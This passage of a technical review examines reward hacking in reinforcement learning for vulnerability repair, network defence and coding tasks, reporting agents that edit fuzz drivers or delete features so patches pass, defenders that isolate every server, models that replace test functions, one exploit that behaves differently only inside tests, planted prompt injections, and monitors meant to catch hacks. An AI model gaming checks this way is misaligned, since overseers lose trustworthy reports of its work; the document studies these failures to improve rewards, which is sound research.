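if (!parse(name, &type)) return NULL;
if (type >= COUNT - 1) return NULL;
table[type] = create_file();
```

The PoC is a name that parses correctly to a number beyond the end of the table. The developer's patch rejects it on the second line, while the incorrect patch rejects it on the first, because the added `!` reverses the test and rejects every name that parses. Valid numbers therefore never reach the table either, so the function no longer works. Its second line is also off by one and would reject the last valid number. The incorrect patch may also add a flaw, since a name that fails to parse now gets past the first line with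 whatever value `type` holds. The patch still builds, stops the PoC and passes the project's tests, none of which creates a file through this function and checks the result.

Some patches remove the feature that contains the flaw. Shen and colleagues report that Buttercup, one of the top systems in the AIxCC contest, fixed an overflow in the network library nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that reads details of encrypted connections. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that left the vulnerable video library unchanged and edited the fuzz driver, the small test program that feeds it input. The edit changed how the driver reserved memory, which made the crash disappear, but other programs that use the library were no safer.

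The last type of patch closes one route of attack and leaves others open. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) traces an example in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive entry named `../escape.txt` could write a file outside the target folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the new file's full path starts with the target folder's path. This stops the original attack, but the check compares characters and not folder names. If the target is `/tmp/x/target`, a file in the neighbouring folder `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` passes because its path starts with the same characters. Replaying the original attack would never have revealed this gap, which the developers closed more than nine years later by comparing against the folder's path plus a final slash.

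### How many accepted patches fail further tests

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. To stop agents from reciting fixes seen in training, they moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code. They also chose vulnerabilities where the developer's fix lies outside the functions that were active when the program crashed, so adding a check at the crash site is less likely to be the right fix.

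For each task they ran fuzzers, which automatically generate large numbers of inputs. Some inputs crash the vulnerable program but not a carefully reviewed reference fix, and a good patch must prevent all of these crashes. On inputs that crash neither program, a good patch must give the same output as the reference fix and cause no new memory errors. It must also pass every project test that the reference fix passes. The table shows results for five of the 11 agents and the average for all 11.

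| Agent | PoC stopped (%) | All crashing inputs stopped (%) | Behaviour preserved (%) | Everything passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
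| Average of 11 agents | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

On average, agents stop the PoC on 83.1% of tasks but pass every check on only 45.3%. Ranking agents by how often they stop the PoC also works badly. OpenHands with GPT-5 stops far more PoCs than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solves slightly fewer tasks.

This gap exaggerates the weakness of the usual check, which also runs the project's tests. Shen and colleagues don't report a score for the PoC and project tests together, but their other results bound it. When they dropped only the output comparison from the full check, the average success rate rose by 8.1 points, to about 53%. The usual check is looser than that, so it would accept at least 53% of attempts. It would accept at most about 75%, because it can't accept more than either of its two parts does alone. About 15% to 40% of the patches that pass the usual check would therefore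 fail the full one. Shen and colleagues also cite a similar range from a study of AIxCC, in which 16% to 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code were wrong despite passing every automatic check.

Most of the rejected patches were in fact flawed. Among the Codex patches, 81 stopped the PoC but failed a later test, and 41 of those added an incomplete check near the crash. Another 18 failed only the comparison of outputs, which could reject a correct patch over a harmless difference, but Shen and colleagues reviewed all 18 by hand and found that none fixed the vulnerability. The full check is also sometimes too lenient, since about 7% of the Codex and Atlantis patches that passed it left part of the underlying mistake in place.

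Iranmanesh and colleagues tested patches with an attacker instead of a fixed set of inputs. In their system, P2Patch, one agent writes a working exploit from a description of a known flaw, and a second patches the program until that exploit fails. The first agent then attacks the patched version. They ran it on 101 vulnerabilities, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both agents. In 41 runs (41%), the attacker found another exploit for the same weakness after the patch had blocked the first one. It found 68 in total, and four runs were still producing new exploits when they reached the four-round limit.

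Iranmanesh and colleagues call the 41% an upper bound on the rate of distinct bypasses, because the software confirmed that each new exploit worked but not that it took a new route. The patches had also passed only the PoC step by then, since the regression tests ran last. However, a limited search misses some bypasses. With other models in both roles, the rate ranged from 31% to 47%.

People had also written 324 exploits that the official fixes block, and the agents never saw these. When the system stopped after the first exploit failed, its patches blocked an average of 80.9% of these hand-written exploits across the 101 vulnerabilities, counting three with no accepted patch as zero. With the attack rounds, the average rose to 84.7%. LoopRepair, an existing repair tool that replays one crashing input, reported patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. Of the 39 that could be scored, only 10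 had a patch that blocked every hand-written exploit.

Two reviewers then examined each patch that had passed all the automatic checks, including the regression tests. They didn't know which model had written it, and they looked for problems such as lost functionality, weakened security code or tampering with tests. They rejected one of 99 patches by Claude Haiku 4.5, but 26 of 92 by GPT-5.6-luna, the cheapest model in the comparison. The same automatic checks can therefore be fairly reliable for one model and poor for another. This matters for small models, whose patches may well resemble those of the weaker model.

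Zheng and colleagues also checked patches by hand. Their system, CodeMechanic, deliberately writes guards at the crash site. It works out which block of memory the program was meant to stay within and stops the program just before it accesses anything outside that block. They present this as a temporary measure that turns a possible takeover into a controlled shutdown while developers work on a proper fix. On 101 real bugs, CodeMechanic's patches matched the behavior of the developers' patches 3.4 times as often as those of PatchAgent, another repair agent, and 4.3 times as often as those of San2Patch. These ratios show that a crash guard is sometimes the right repair, but they don't give the share of accepted patches that are wrong. In an earlier study cited in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026), about 60% of fixes changed a function that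 was active at the time of the crash.

In *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?*, Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus (2025) wrote 91 working exploits for a set of 143 vulnerable smart contracts and got seven repair tools to run. Depending on the tool, the repairs stopped between 29% and 74% of the exploits. These rates measure an earlier stage than PatchBench's higher figure of 83.1%. Most such tools validate a patch with a static analyser, so for many of these repairs the exploit replay was a new test, not one they had already passed. One tool in the paper's literature review, RLRep, uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on compilation, a vulnerability detector and two measures of the code's text, none of which runs an exploit.

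No single percentage describes how often the usual check is wrong, and much of the variation between studies comes from what they measured. PatchBench selected bugs on which crash guards tend to fail, and it also counts changes in behaviour as failures. P2Patch counts a patch as bypassed if a determined attacker finds any other way in, and many of its Java cases involve file paths or injected commands, where attackers can often reach one weakness by several routes. Results also depend on the model, as the reviewers' verdicts on GPT-5.6-luna show.

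### From an exploitable reward to a learned habit

The patches in these audits came from prompted agents and repair tools. They show that a reward based on the validity check can be exploited, but they don't show that a small model trained on that reward will learn to exploit it. That depends on which patches the model generates during training. A short calculation with GRPO shows how the model could learn to exploit the reward.

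Suppose a model writes eight patches for one vulnerability, and four pass the validity check. Of those four, one fixes the root cause and three are crash guards that stop the PoC. Each accepted patch gets a reward of 1 and each failed patch gets 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted patch has an advantage of +1 and each failed patch has an advantage of −1. Training reinforces each guard as much as the root-cause fix, but it reinforces guards three times as much in total because the model wrote three times as many.

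This can widen the lead that guards already have. In a toy model with one adjustable score for each of the three kinds of patch, a large update with these advantages raises the share of guards from 37.5% to 55.1%, but the share of root-cause fixes only from 12.5% to 14.3%. The acceptance rate rises from 50% to 69%, which would look like progress on a training chart, but the share of accepted patches that fix the root cause falls from 25% to about 21%. The numbers would differ for a real language model, which shares its parameters between all kinds of patch. If root-cause fixes were more common than guards at the start, the same process would favour them.

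If the check rejected the three guards, the root-cause fix would have an advantage of +2.65 and every other patch −0.38. But if the model had written no root-cause fix, all eight patches would earn 0 under this stricter check and the model would learn nothing from that vulnerability, whereas under the weak check it would learn to write guards.

Hard tasks force a choice between the weak PoC reward and the strict one. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 of the 213 PatchBench tasks. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the PoC on all but six of the 213, so at least 61 of its patches for those 67 tasks would have received the full PoC reward. A small model in training would rarely do better on such tasks, so the PoC reward would reinforce almost only bad patches, and the strict reward would give it almost nothing to learn from.

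### An audit of code-training environments

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) studies a setting closer to actual training. Its tasks are ordinary bug repairs in Python projects, not vulnerability fixes, but the reward has the same weakness because a patch succeeds if it passes the task's tests.

Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. He showed the model the tests and the beginning of the correct patch, and told it not to reproduce that patch. He then ran each passing patch and the correct one on other inputs, and counted the passing patch as an exploit if any result differed. The model found exploits for 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. One exploit checked which functions were running and changed its behaviour only inside the two test functions.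 Some differences don't matter, however, and on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

A model asked to cheat sometimes fixes the bug instead. When Rajan hid the correct patch from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the correct fix. If a bug needs only a small change, repairing it is often the shortest way to pass the tests. This counts against assuming that a model under pressure to pass will always drift towards shortcuts.

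Rajan also examined patches that had already been used as training data. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on 5,016 repair attempts that counted as successful because their patches passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of the patches that differed from the correct fix with that fix, and 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. A reviewing model classified 60 of these, or 6.9% of the 873, as wrong fixes and most of the rest as harmless. When a second model also reviewed them, the share of wrong fixes was 6.4% if both models had to classify a patch as wrong and 10.5% if one was enough. No person labelled any of these cases.

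Some of the wrong fixes would affect security. In code that issues login tokens, one removed the requirement for an encrypted connection and the check on the signature method. Another detected the random numbers used by the tests and looked up its answers in a table. SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained by imitating these attempts, not with GRPO, but under both methods the tests determine which patches the model learns to produce. Rajan does not claim that the bad examples changed the model's behaviour. He cites a controlled GRPO experiment on simple Python problems in which leaky tests changed the score on unseen problems by only 0.20 points.

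When Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests failed on the correct patch. Adding such tests to a reward would penalize correct patches. Rajan therefore discarded any new test that failed on the correct patch, and a judge model then decided whether the remaining tests would block the exploits. Rajan checked the verdicts by running the tests, and 16 of the 42 "yes" verdicts that could be checked this way were wrong. Only one of the seven exploitable tasks that the judge reported as repaired had been repaired.

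Running each test on both the correct patch and the wrong one works much better. For 324 wrong fixes in the same training data, Rajan's software produced 290 tests that the correct patch passes and the wrong one fails. The method needs a known wrong patch and a trustworthy correct patch, and many vulnerability datasets lack a trustworthy correct patch.

### When the reference patch is incomplete

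A faulty reference patch can also make a check reject good work. *MiMo-V2.6* raises this problem for models that write PoCs. If the reward requires that a PoC not work on the patched version, it rejects any genuine exploit that the patch fails to block.

In the plexus-utils example, suppose a model looks for a way to write outside the target folder, and the reward uses the 2016 fix as its reference. An archive that writes to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` exploits the right weakness, but it works both before and after the fix, so it gets no reward. If three of eight attempts use the ordinary `../` attack, one writes to the neighbouring folder and four fail, the neighbouring-folder exploit gets an advantage of −0.77, the same as the failures. Training would make the model less likely to try this attack, which the developers took nine years to notice.

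Incomplete fixes are common enough to matter. Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote 66 exploits that still work after the official fix, covering 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities they studied. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps. The two-version check would reject all 66 exploits. An ordinary model would run into such gaps less often, because the researchers were looking for them. Shen and colleagues found a worse case in ARVO, the collection of reproducible bugs they used as a source. One commit labelled as a security fix changed only how the fuzzer interprets its input and left the vulnerable code unchanged.

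*MiMo-V2.6* matches the crash to the original bug report, which avoids this problem only for flaws that crash the program. Extracting an archive's files into the wrong folder causes no crash, so a check for that flaw would have to look for the misplaced file. Iranmanesh and colleagues require each exploit to check directly for the security effect. They also distinguish a blocked attack from an inconclusive run, such as one that timed out or failed to build. A check that treats "no crash" as success would reward a patch that broke the test setup.

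### What better checks cost

The most direct improvement is to test patches against more exploits, which can be generated quickly for memory errors. Shen and colleagues ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each per vulnerability. The first, which stays close to the path of the original PoC, found a median of 33 new crashing inputs, and the second, which explores more widely, found a median of four. Testing with these inputs lowered the average pass rate on PatchBench from 83.1% to 65.9%. A trainer could prepare the inputs once and replay them on every patch.

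Tests with fuzzed variants still miss many differences in patch quality. Wang and colleagues compared their repair agent, Kumushi, with Codex on 178 vulnerabilities. The PoC, the project's tests and fuzzed variants showed no clear difference between the two tools. For the 144 bugs where both patches passed, security experts then compared the patches without knowing which tool had written which. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39 (p = 0.0065), and judged the other 37 pairs equal. If the reward uses a fixed set of variants, a model that sees the same vulnerability many times in training can also learn to block only those inputs. Researchers need to keep some exploits out of the reward to detect this.

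An adaptive attacker is a stricter test but costs much more. P2Patch cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt at a repair. If the extra $1.64 applied to eight patches for each of 1,000 vulnerabilities, one pass through the data would cost about $13,000. This estimate is probably too high, because it includes the cost of correcting patches and a trainer would attack only patches that pass the cheaper tests. The reward would also depend on the attacker's skill and luck, so two equally bad patches could receive different scores.

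Testing with new exploits can't detect a patch that removes a feature, because deleted code is hard to attack. Detecting one requires comparing behaviour on harmless inputs. Sarker and Lahiri compare the patched program with the original vulnerable one, which is always available. Their method, DeepDiff, raised the share detected from 6% to 64% among 251 patches that stop the crash but change what the program does. In the OpenSC example, any valid name would expose the bad patch, since the vulnerable program creates a file for it and the patched one doesn't.

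However, some correct patches also change behaviour on harmless inputs. In another OpenSC bug, the program released a file record when an operation returned 0 and then kept using the record. The developer changed the condition so that the program releases the record and reports an error when the result is negative. The old program had continued without crashing on negative results, so the comparison flags the developer's patch. Sarker and Lahiri intend a flag to prompt a developer to look at the change, which is reasonable for code review but hard to turn into an automatic reward.

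If used as a reward, the comparison with the original program could even rank bad patches above good ones. In the mruby example, the vulnerable program produced wrong results for some inputs that did not crash it. The developer's fix corrects those results, so its output differs from the original program's, while the crash guard would leave most of them unchanged. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing with a reference fix, but they had to review the fix for every task by hand and modify the test programs to record their output. This is manageable for 213 tasks but much harder for a training set of thousands.

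Expert review can check directly whether a patch fixes the root cause, and Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that experts notice differences the automatic tests miss. Wang and colleagues also say that expert review doesn't scale. GRPO makes this worse because it needs a verdict on every attempt in a group. During training, experts could realistically review only a sample of accepted patches. This would show whether the share of guards was growing, but it could not supply the reward.

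A judge model could score every patch, but Rajan's results are a reason not to rely on a judge where a test could give the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* uses a related method, called groupwise grading, for agentic tasks in general. It compares the solutions in a group and gives different amounts of credit even to those that pass the tests. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo model, or about $330,000 of $2.6 million.

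Such grading could favor the root-cause fix in the earlier group of eight patches. If a judge gave that fix 1, each guard 0.5 and each failure 0, the fix would have an advantage of +1.98 and each guard +0.54. The three guards together would receive +1.62, less than the single fix. This depends on the judge distinguishing guards from root-cause fixes. If it mistook one guard for a root-cause fix, that guard would receive as much reinforcement as the real fix.

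## Case reports from simulated network defence

A model that defends a network can stop an intruder by disconnecting every machine, much as a bad patch can stop an exploit by deleting the feature it attacks. Rewards for network defence therefore include a penalty for disruption. The size of that penalty can determine whether a model learns to find the intruder or to disconnect every machine.

Training takes place in simulators because an untrained model would do too much damage on a working network. Alerts may be late or false, so besides isolating or patching a machine, the model can investigate it first or keep monitoring.

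### When isolating everything pays

Suppose an intruder is on one of ten servers and stopping the attack earns 10 points. A model that investigates before isolating anything isolates only one server, and it picks the right one in time in 80% of incidents. The table shows the average reward for three policies under three penalties for disruption.

| Policy | 0.1 per isolated server | 1 per server, at most 2 in total | 1 per server, no limit |
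|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigate, then isolate one server | 7.9 | 7 | 7 |
| Isolate all ten servers at once | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Isolating everything gets a higher reward than investigating under both the light penalty and the capped one. Without a cap, investigating gets a higher reward only if the penalty is above about 0.22 per server.

That threshold depends on the model's skill, and rises to about 0.89 for a beginner that finds the right server in only 20% of incidents. A penalty of 0.5 would therefore suit a competent model but teach a beginner to isolate everything. GRPO would then have trouble correcting the habit, because once every attempt in a group isolates all ten servers, their rewards no longer differ. If the penalty is above 2 points per server, the beginner instead does best by doing nothing, much like the vulnerability detector that learned to call every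 function safe.

*Ask the Expert* (2026), which uses a language model to guide the training of a conventional defence agent, warns that simple agents may hesitate while an attacker is moving through the network or "blindly disrupt critical services".

### An alert analyst that disconnected every server

A developer's blog post, *Teaching a 1.5B LLM to be a SOC Analyst* (2026), describes a small language model that learned this shortcut. In a SOC, or security operations centre, analysts monitor a company's alerts. The developer trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on a single GPU of the kind available on free tiers. In the simulator, a scripted attacker works through a chain of stages over 70 or 80 steps, with speed and stealth that vary at random. In one scenario, the attacker steals a software team's access token, plants a poisoned software package, moves into the payments system and then copies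 data out of a warehouse.

The model's average score was high early in training, but the spread of scores within each batch was exactly 0.0. This was suspicious because the attacker's behaviour varied, so a defender that let an attack develop should score better in some episodes than in others. The developer found that the simulator capped the disruption penalty at each step. This made isolating every server on the first move the best possible policy, and the model had learned to do it.

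The developer removed the cap so that the penalty grew with every isolated server. The model then learned another shortcut, which was to isolate the first server on its list of valid targets before any alert had arrived. That server was the first link in the attacker's chain, so the attack ended at once and the model received the full bonus for a clean finish.

The second shortcut has a different cause. The simulator made the entry point predictable, so the model could learn where attacks begin without learning to read alerts. The reward was right to value stopping an attack by isolating one server, which is good defence. Shuffling the list and varying the entry point would have addressed the problem directly. Instead, the developer added a bonus of 1.5 for isolating a target after an investigation confirmed it was compromised. This makes investigation more attractive, but a blind first move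 could still earn the bonus for ending the attack unless the developer also changed that rule. Three other reward terms encouraged varied actions and attention to the alerts.

The final model chose valid actions 98.3% of the time, up from about 59% at the start of the main training stage. On a fourth scenario held out of training, its average return was 5.48, compared with 4.91 for the untrained model and 3.05 for a set of fixed rules. The post presents this as evidence that the model learned a general way of defending networks.

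The evidence for that is weak. The trained model did about as well as the untrained one on the three scenarios used in training, so training would need to have taught it something that helped only on the unfamiliar scenario. On one of the three, an identity takeover, it scored 1.14 while the fixed rules scored 2.99. Returns in that scenario had a standard deviation of 2.58. If they varied as much in the unfamiliar scenario, the gap of 0.57 over 30 episodes would be smaller than its standard error of about 0.67.

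The post also reports no separate figure for servers kept online or attacks stopped. If the returns include the bonus for confirmed targets, collecting it once more in 38% of episodes would account for the whole gap. The post is a convincing example of how a capped penalty can go wrong, because the mechanism is simple and the developer had no reason to invent an embarrassing failure. It can't show how often such failures occur, because it is one person's account of one project.

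### A reward that ranked the careful model last

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested language models in a simulator that has a similar weakness. The defender has 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, and can isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. The attacker has planted text in some of the evidence to trick the model into a harmful action. A correct containment action earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, but the total deduction for wrong actions is capped for each category. Each step loses 0.1.

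An action that is right with probability $q$ therefore changes the reward by $q - 0.5(1-q) - 0.1$ on average, which is positive if $q$ is above 40%. Once the penalty for mistakes reaches its cap, another mistake loses only the 0.1 deducted for each step, so a guess raises the reward on average if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. These figures leave out a separate penalty for obeying planted text. Barnes acknowledges that a model can earn a high reward by trying every available action, and says the total reward isn't enough to judge whether a model is ready for use.

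Four large models each handled 40 incidents. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of them and had an average reward of 3.07. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 45% and had the lowest average reward of the four, 2.37. Sonnet took no containment action in 37.5% of incidents, so its lower score partly reflects attacks it failed to contain. But the reward alone doesn't show whether a model is too cautious or interrupts legitimate services.

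Barnes also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on this reward, using a variant of GRPO that normalises each part of the reward separately. The trained model took a wrong action in 70% of incidents and a correct one in 47.5%, and submitted a final report in 25%. He concludes that reinforcement learning on this reward alone was insufficient. He gives no figures for the model before training, so the experiment doesn't show whether training made it more disruptive.

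### Training an attacker and a defender together

A student project at Stanford University used a more realistic setting, in which two copies of a small open model issued real commands to real services. The students set up a network of four machines in software containers: a web server, a name server, a file server and a database. They built weaknesses into each machine, including web pages that run an attacker's commands, passwords left in the database, and maintenance scripts that any user can edit but that run with full privileges.

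Both agents used Qwen3.5-9B and a smaller policy. At each step, the smaller policy chose a machine and a tool, and the language model wrote the command. A separate program blocked destructive or out-of-scope commands, ran the rest, and inspected the network to compute the reward. The students trained both the policy and the language model with PPO.

The attacker's reward rose in steps, from 0.5 for obtaining passwords to 1.5 for running code on a target, 3.5 for reading a secret file as an ordinary user and 8 for reading one that only root can open. It earned reward only by reaching a higher step, so it couldn't repeat one success for more points. The defender lost whatever the attacker gained. It also earned 0.4 to 0.5 for each type of weakness it closed and lost 0.4 for each required service that went offline.

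The penalty for lost services looks too small. Switching off the web server would cost the defender 0.4 in reward. If the inspection then counted three of the server's weaknesses as closed, the defender would gain at least 1.2 and would also block some of the attacker's routes. The students report no such shutdowns, which the command filter may have prevented. They also don't report how long services stayed available, so we can't tell from the results whether the penalty worked.

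A published sample episode shows a milder form of disruption. The defender deleted a vulnerable download page and a vulnerable network-test page, which removed the features along with the flaws but left the web server running. The deletions didn't stop the attacker, who meanwhile logged in to the same server with a stolen password and read the user's secret file.

The students mainly measured the defender by the share of its commands that ran without errors, which rose from 51% before training to 76% after. This is a weak measure of protection. In the sample episode, nine of the defender's 13 commands delete web pages, and two of those nine repeat earlier deletions. The defender used `rm -f`, which reports success even if the file doesn't exist, so a defender could raise its score by deleting files that are already gone. The students note that the trained defender tended to repeat its most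 reliable fix within an episode and tried no wider a range of repairs than the untrained model.

The attacker improved more clearly. It obtained passwords in 71% of episodes, compared with 5% for the untrained model, and read a user's secret file in 21%, compared with 2%. It reached root only once, at the fourth of about 16 training updates. Because this success came so early and the attacker never repeated it, it is weak evidence that training taught the attacker to reach root.

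The project also shows that average reward can be a poor measure of skill. In early versions, a bonus for valid commands led the attacker to repeatedly run port scans, which only check whether a service answers. It also received a bonus for leaking passwords, which led it to stop once it had them. The students reduced the first bonus, removed the second and penalised repeated scans. A 2-billion-parameter model earned increasing reward during training but rarely got past harmless connection tests. The 9-billion-parameter attacker ended with a lower average reward than its untrained version because it attempted difficult intrusions that usually failed, yet it got much further into the network.

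All of these results come from one training run per setting, with short episodes and few updates. The students treat them as evidence that the method can help, not as an estimate of how much it helps on average. They also tuned the reward heavily for this one network, so the same reward values might fail on another.

### Controlled tests with agents that are not language models

More systematic evidence comes from small neural networks that read a list of numbers and choose from a fixed menu of actions. They start training with no information about computers, so the behaviour they learn may not carry over to language models. But training them takes so little compute that researchers can repeat it many times and separate the effect of a reward from chance.

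Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained 25 agents for each reward they tested in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. One of their simulators, a version of CAGE 2, has 13 machines in three zones: staff computers, enterprise servers and an operational zone that contains the attacker's target. Restoring a machine from a clean copy removes the attacker but interrupts whoever is using it. The standard reward deducts 1 point per restoration, 0.1 per step for each compromised staff computer, 1 for each compromised enterprise server and 10 for each successful attack on the operational server.

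Bates and colleagues compared it with simpler rewards that have no charge for restoration. The table shows averages per episode of 100 steps.

| Reward | All restorations | Staff computers restored | Enterprise servers restored | Attacks on the operational server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a charge for restoring | 85.6 | 16.3 | 57.4 | 0.03 |
| +1 while the attacker is confined to the staff zone | 66.3 | 62.9 | 3.0 | 0.28 |
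| The same, and −1 for an attack on the operational server | 75.2 | 62.9 | 5.2 | 2.56 |
| Only −1 for an attack on the operational server | 28.6 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.93 |

The agents explicitly penalised for restoring machines did so most often. Bates and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages agents from restoring staff computers, since one restoration carries the same penalty as leaving such a computer compromised for ten steps. The attacker keeps its foothold there and repeatedly breaks into the enterprise servers, which the agent has to restore. A penalty for disruption can thus increase disruption if it discourages early action that would have prevented later disruption.

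Bates and colleagues conclude that the simple positive reward gives better defence, but whether it does depends on what a company values. Agents trained with that reward allowed about nine times as many attacks on the operational server as the standard agents, although both numbers are small.

The main score counts compromised machines and ignores interrupted services. In a second, more abstract simulator, agents earned +1 whenever no machine was compromised. When the attacker moved first, they restored a machine on all 100 steps and got the best possible score. The attacker in that simulator attacks on 90% of steps and never fails, so constant restoration makes sense there, but on a real network it would mean that some machine was always being rebuilt. When the defender moved first, the same reward led agents to place decoys on about 99 steps and restore almost nothing. The reward did not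 favour either policy, and the turn order determined which one the agents learned.

In *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers for such problems and found an average of 5.8 out of 11 common methodological faults per paper. About 35% of the papers had at least minor errors in how they modelled the security task. This category includes badly aligned rewards, and one example in the review is a defence policy that locks every account. But most of the errors were in how the simulators represented the system's state and how it changed, so the 35% is not an estimate of how often rewards fail.

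The controlled tests used the CAGE 2 network and its standard reward, where 0 is a perfect score. Agents trained with the defender moving first averaged −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained against an attacker that headed straight for the operational server scored −19.0 against that attacker, but −104.1 against one that tried to compromise the whole network on the way. Training against both attackers improved the score against the second to −79.2 but worsened the score against the first to −40.2.

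These tests show that a defence policy can depend heavily on one attacker's timing and route. They aren't evidence of the disruption shortcut, because the total score combines damage from the attack with the penalty for restoring machines. But a score of −17.2 means that those agents restored at most 17 machines per episode on average, far fewer than the 86 that Bates and colleagues found under the same standard reward. The two studies gave their agents different observations and available actions, and the episodes may also have differed in length. The amount a defender disrupts a network can therefore vary widely under the same reward function.

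## Experiments in which small models are given a flawed reward on purpose

In most of the security studies above, nobody could compute a true score for every answer, so it is hard to tell how often training taught a model to cheat. Other researchers avoid this problem by planting a loophole in a task whose true score a program can check. They train the model only on the flawed reward and count the answers that earn it without solving the task. Nearly all of these experiments use ordinary coding problems, not security tasks. In this section, a "hack" or "exploit" is a trick against the program that grades the answer, not an attack on software.

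*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple number game. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3, 5 and 7 to reach 26 (3 × 7 + 5). It receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with the test, and it can edit both. This means it can also earn the reward by changing the target to 15 and answering 3 + 5 + 7, or by making the test always pass. A separate program detects every hack by checking the answer against the original puzzle.

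### A small model that replaced its tests

In December 2025, a team from MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, published *Steering RL Training*, an experiment with a loophole that a careless developer could easily create. Qwen3-4B wrote solutions to medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The prompt named the function that would evaluate the solution, `run_tests()`. If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned 0.5.

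Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. It was then trained with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 answers per problem and 256 per step. In every run without a remedy, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. On test problems, where the evaluation function had different names, the trained model hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but still replaced the tests.

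At the starting rate, an attempted hack would appear about once every four steps (256 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.23 per step). GRPO can still amplify it, because a hack that succeeds on a problem where the other 15 answers fail gets an advantage of about +3.87.

Hard problems produce many such groups. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, extended the experiment to ten runs per setting and 400 steps. Without a monitor, hacking took over in all ten runs on the original problems. On an easier set, it took over in only six of ten and started about 70 steps later. When several answers in a group are correct, the reward for a hack no longer stands out from the rest.

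### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompting

*Steering RL Training* compared three remedies, two of which need a monitor that flags suspected hacks. A *penalty* takes 3 points from each flagged answer, while *screening* leaves flagged answers out of the update. *Inoculation prompting*, which needs no monitor, adds an instruction during training that encourages the model to hack. The researchers remove the instruction afterwards, hoping that the model has learned to hack only on request.

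With a perfect monitor based on the hidden tests, penalties held the hacking rate near 0% and screening held it at 0.9%. Models trained either way solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Screening may have been slightly less effective because it removed only successful hacks. It kept answers that solved the problem and also replaced the tests, so the model replaced tests increasingly often.

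A model can still gain by hacking when the monitor is imperfect. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a caught hack gets only the 0.5 points for formatting and a missed one gets 3.5, so hacks average 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points. An honest but wrong answer gets 0.5, so hacking still scores higher on problems the model can't solve. One of three runs with such a monitor ended in frequent hacking. A penalty of 4 points would lower the average for hacks to −0.1, but it would also do more harm when the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake.

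Inoculation prompting gave modest and unreliable protection. After the instruction was removed, some runs rarely hacked and others hacked almost every time. The instruction that protected best also reduced coding performance the most. On Countdown-Code, inoculation prompting nearly eliminated hacking after the instruction was removed, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered.

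Penalties worked better there, reducing hacking to below 20% while the true score kept improving, even though a detected hack kept between a quarter and three quarters of its reward. This was probably because the model could solve most of the puzzles, so a penalised hack often scored below its group's average. If a small model can't repair a vulnerability, a hack with the same penalty would still be the best-scoring answer in its group.

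*Steering RL Training* used three runs per setting, which is too few to establish that a remedy works. Most of its runs ended with either almost no hacking or hacking in 40 to 60% of answers. A remedy that fails in a third of runs would still have about a 30% chance of succeeding in all three.

One of the apparent successes was a penalty based on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It prevented hacking in all three runs, but in the ten-run experiments by Wong and colleagues, simple penalties based on a probe or a judge model failed in most runs. Chance may explain the difference, but the earlier monitors were also more specific. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of the loophole, and the judge's instructions described it, whereas the later monitors were built using only general information about hacking. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on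 hacks from their own environment, it suppressed hacking. Monitors therefore seem to work best against loopholes that developers already know about and could close directly.

### When the model gets past the monitor

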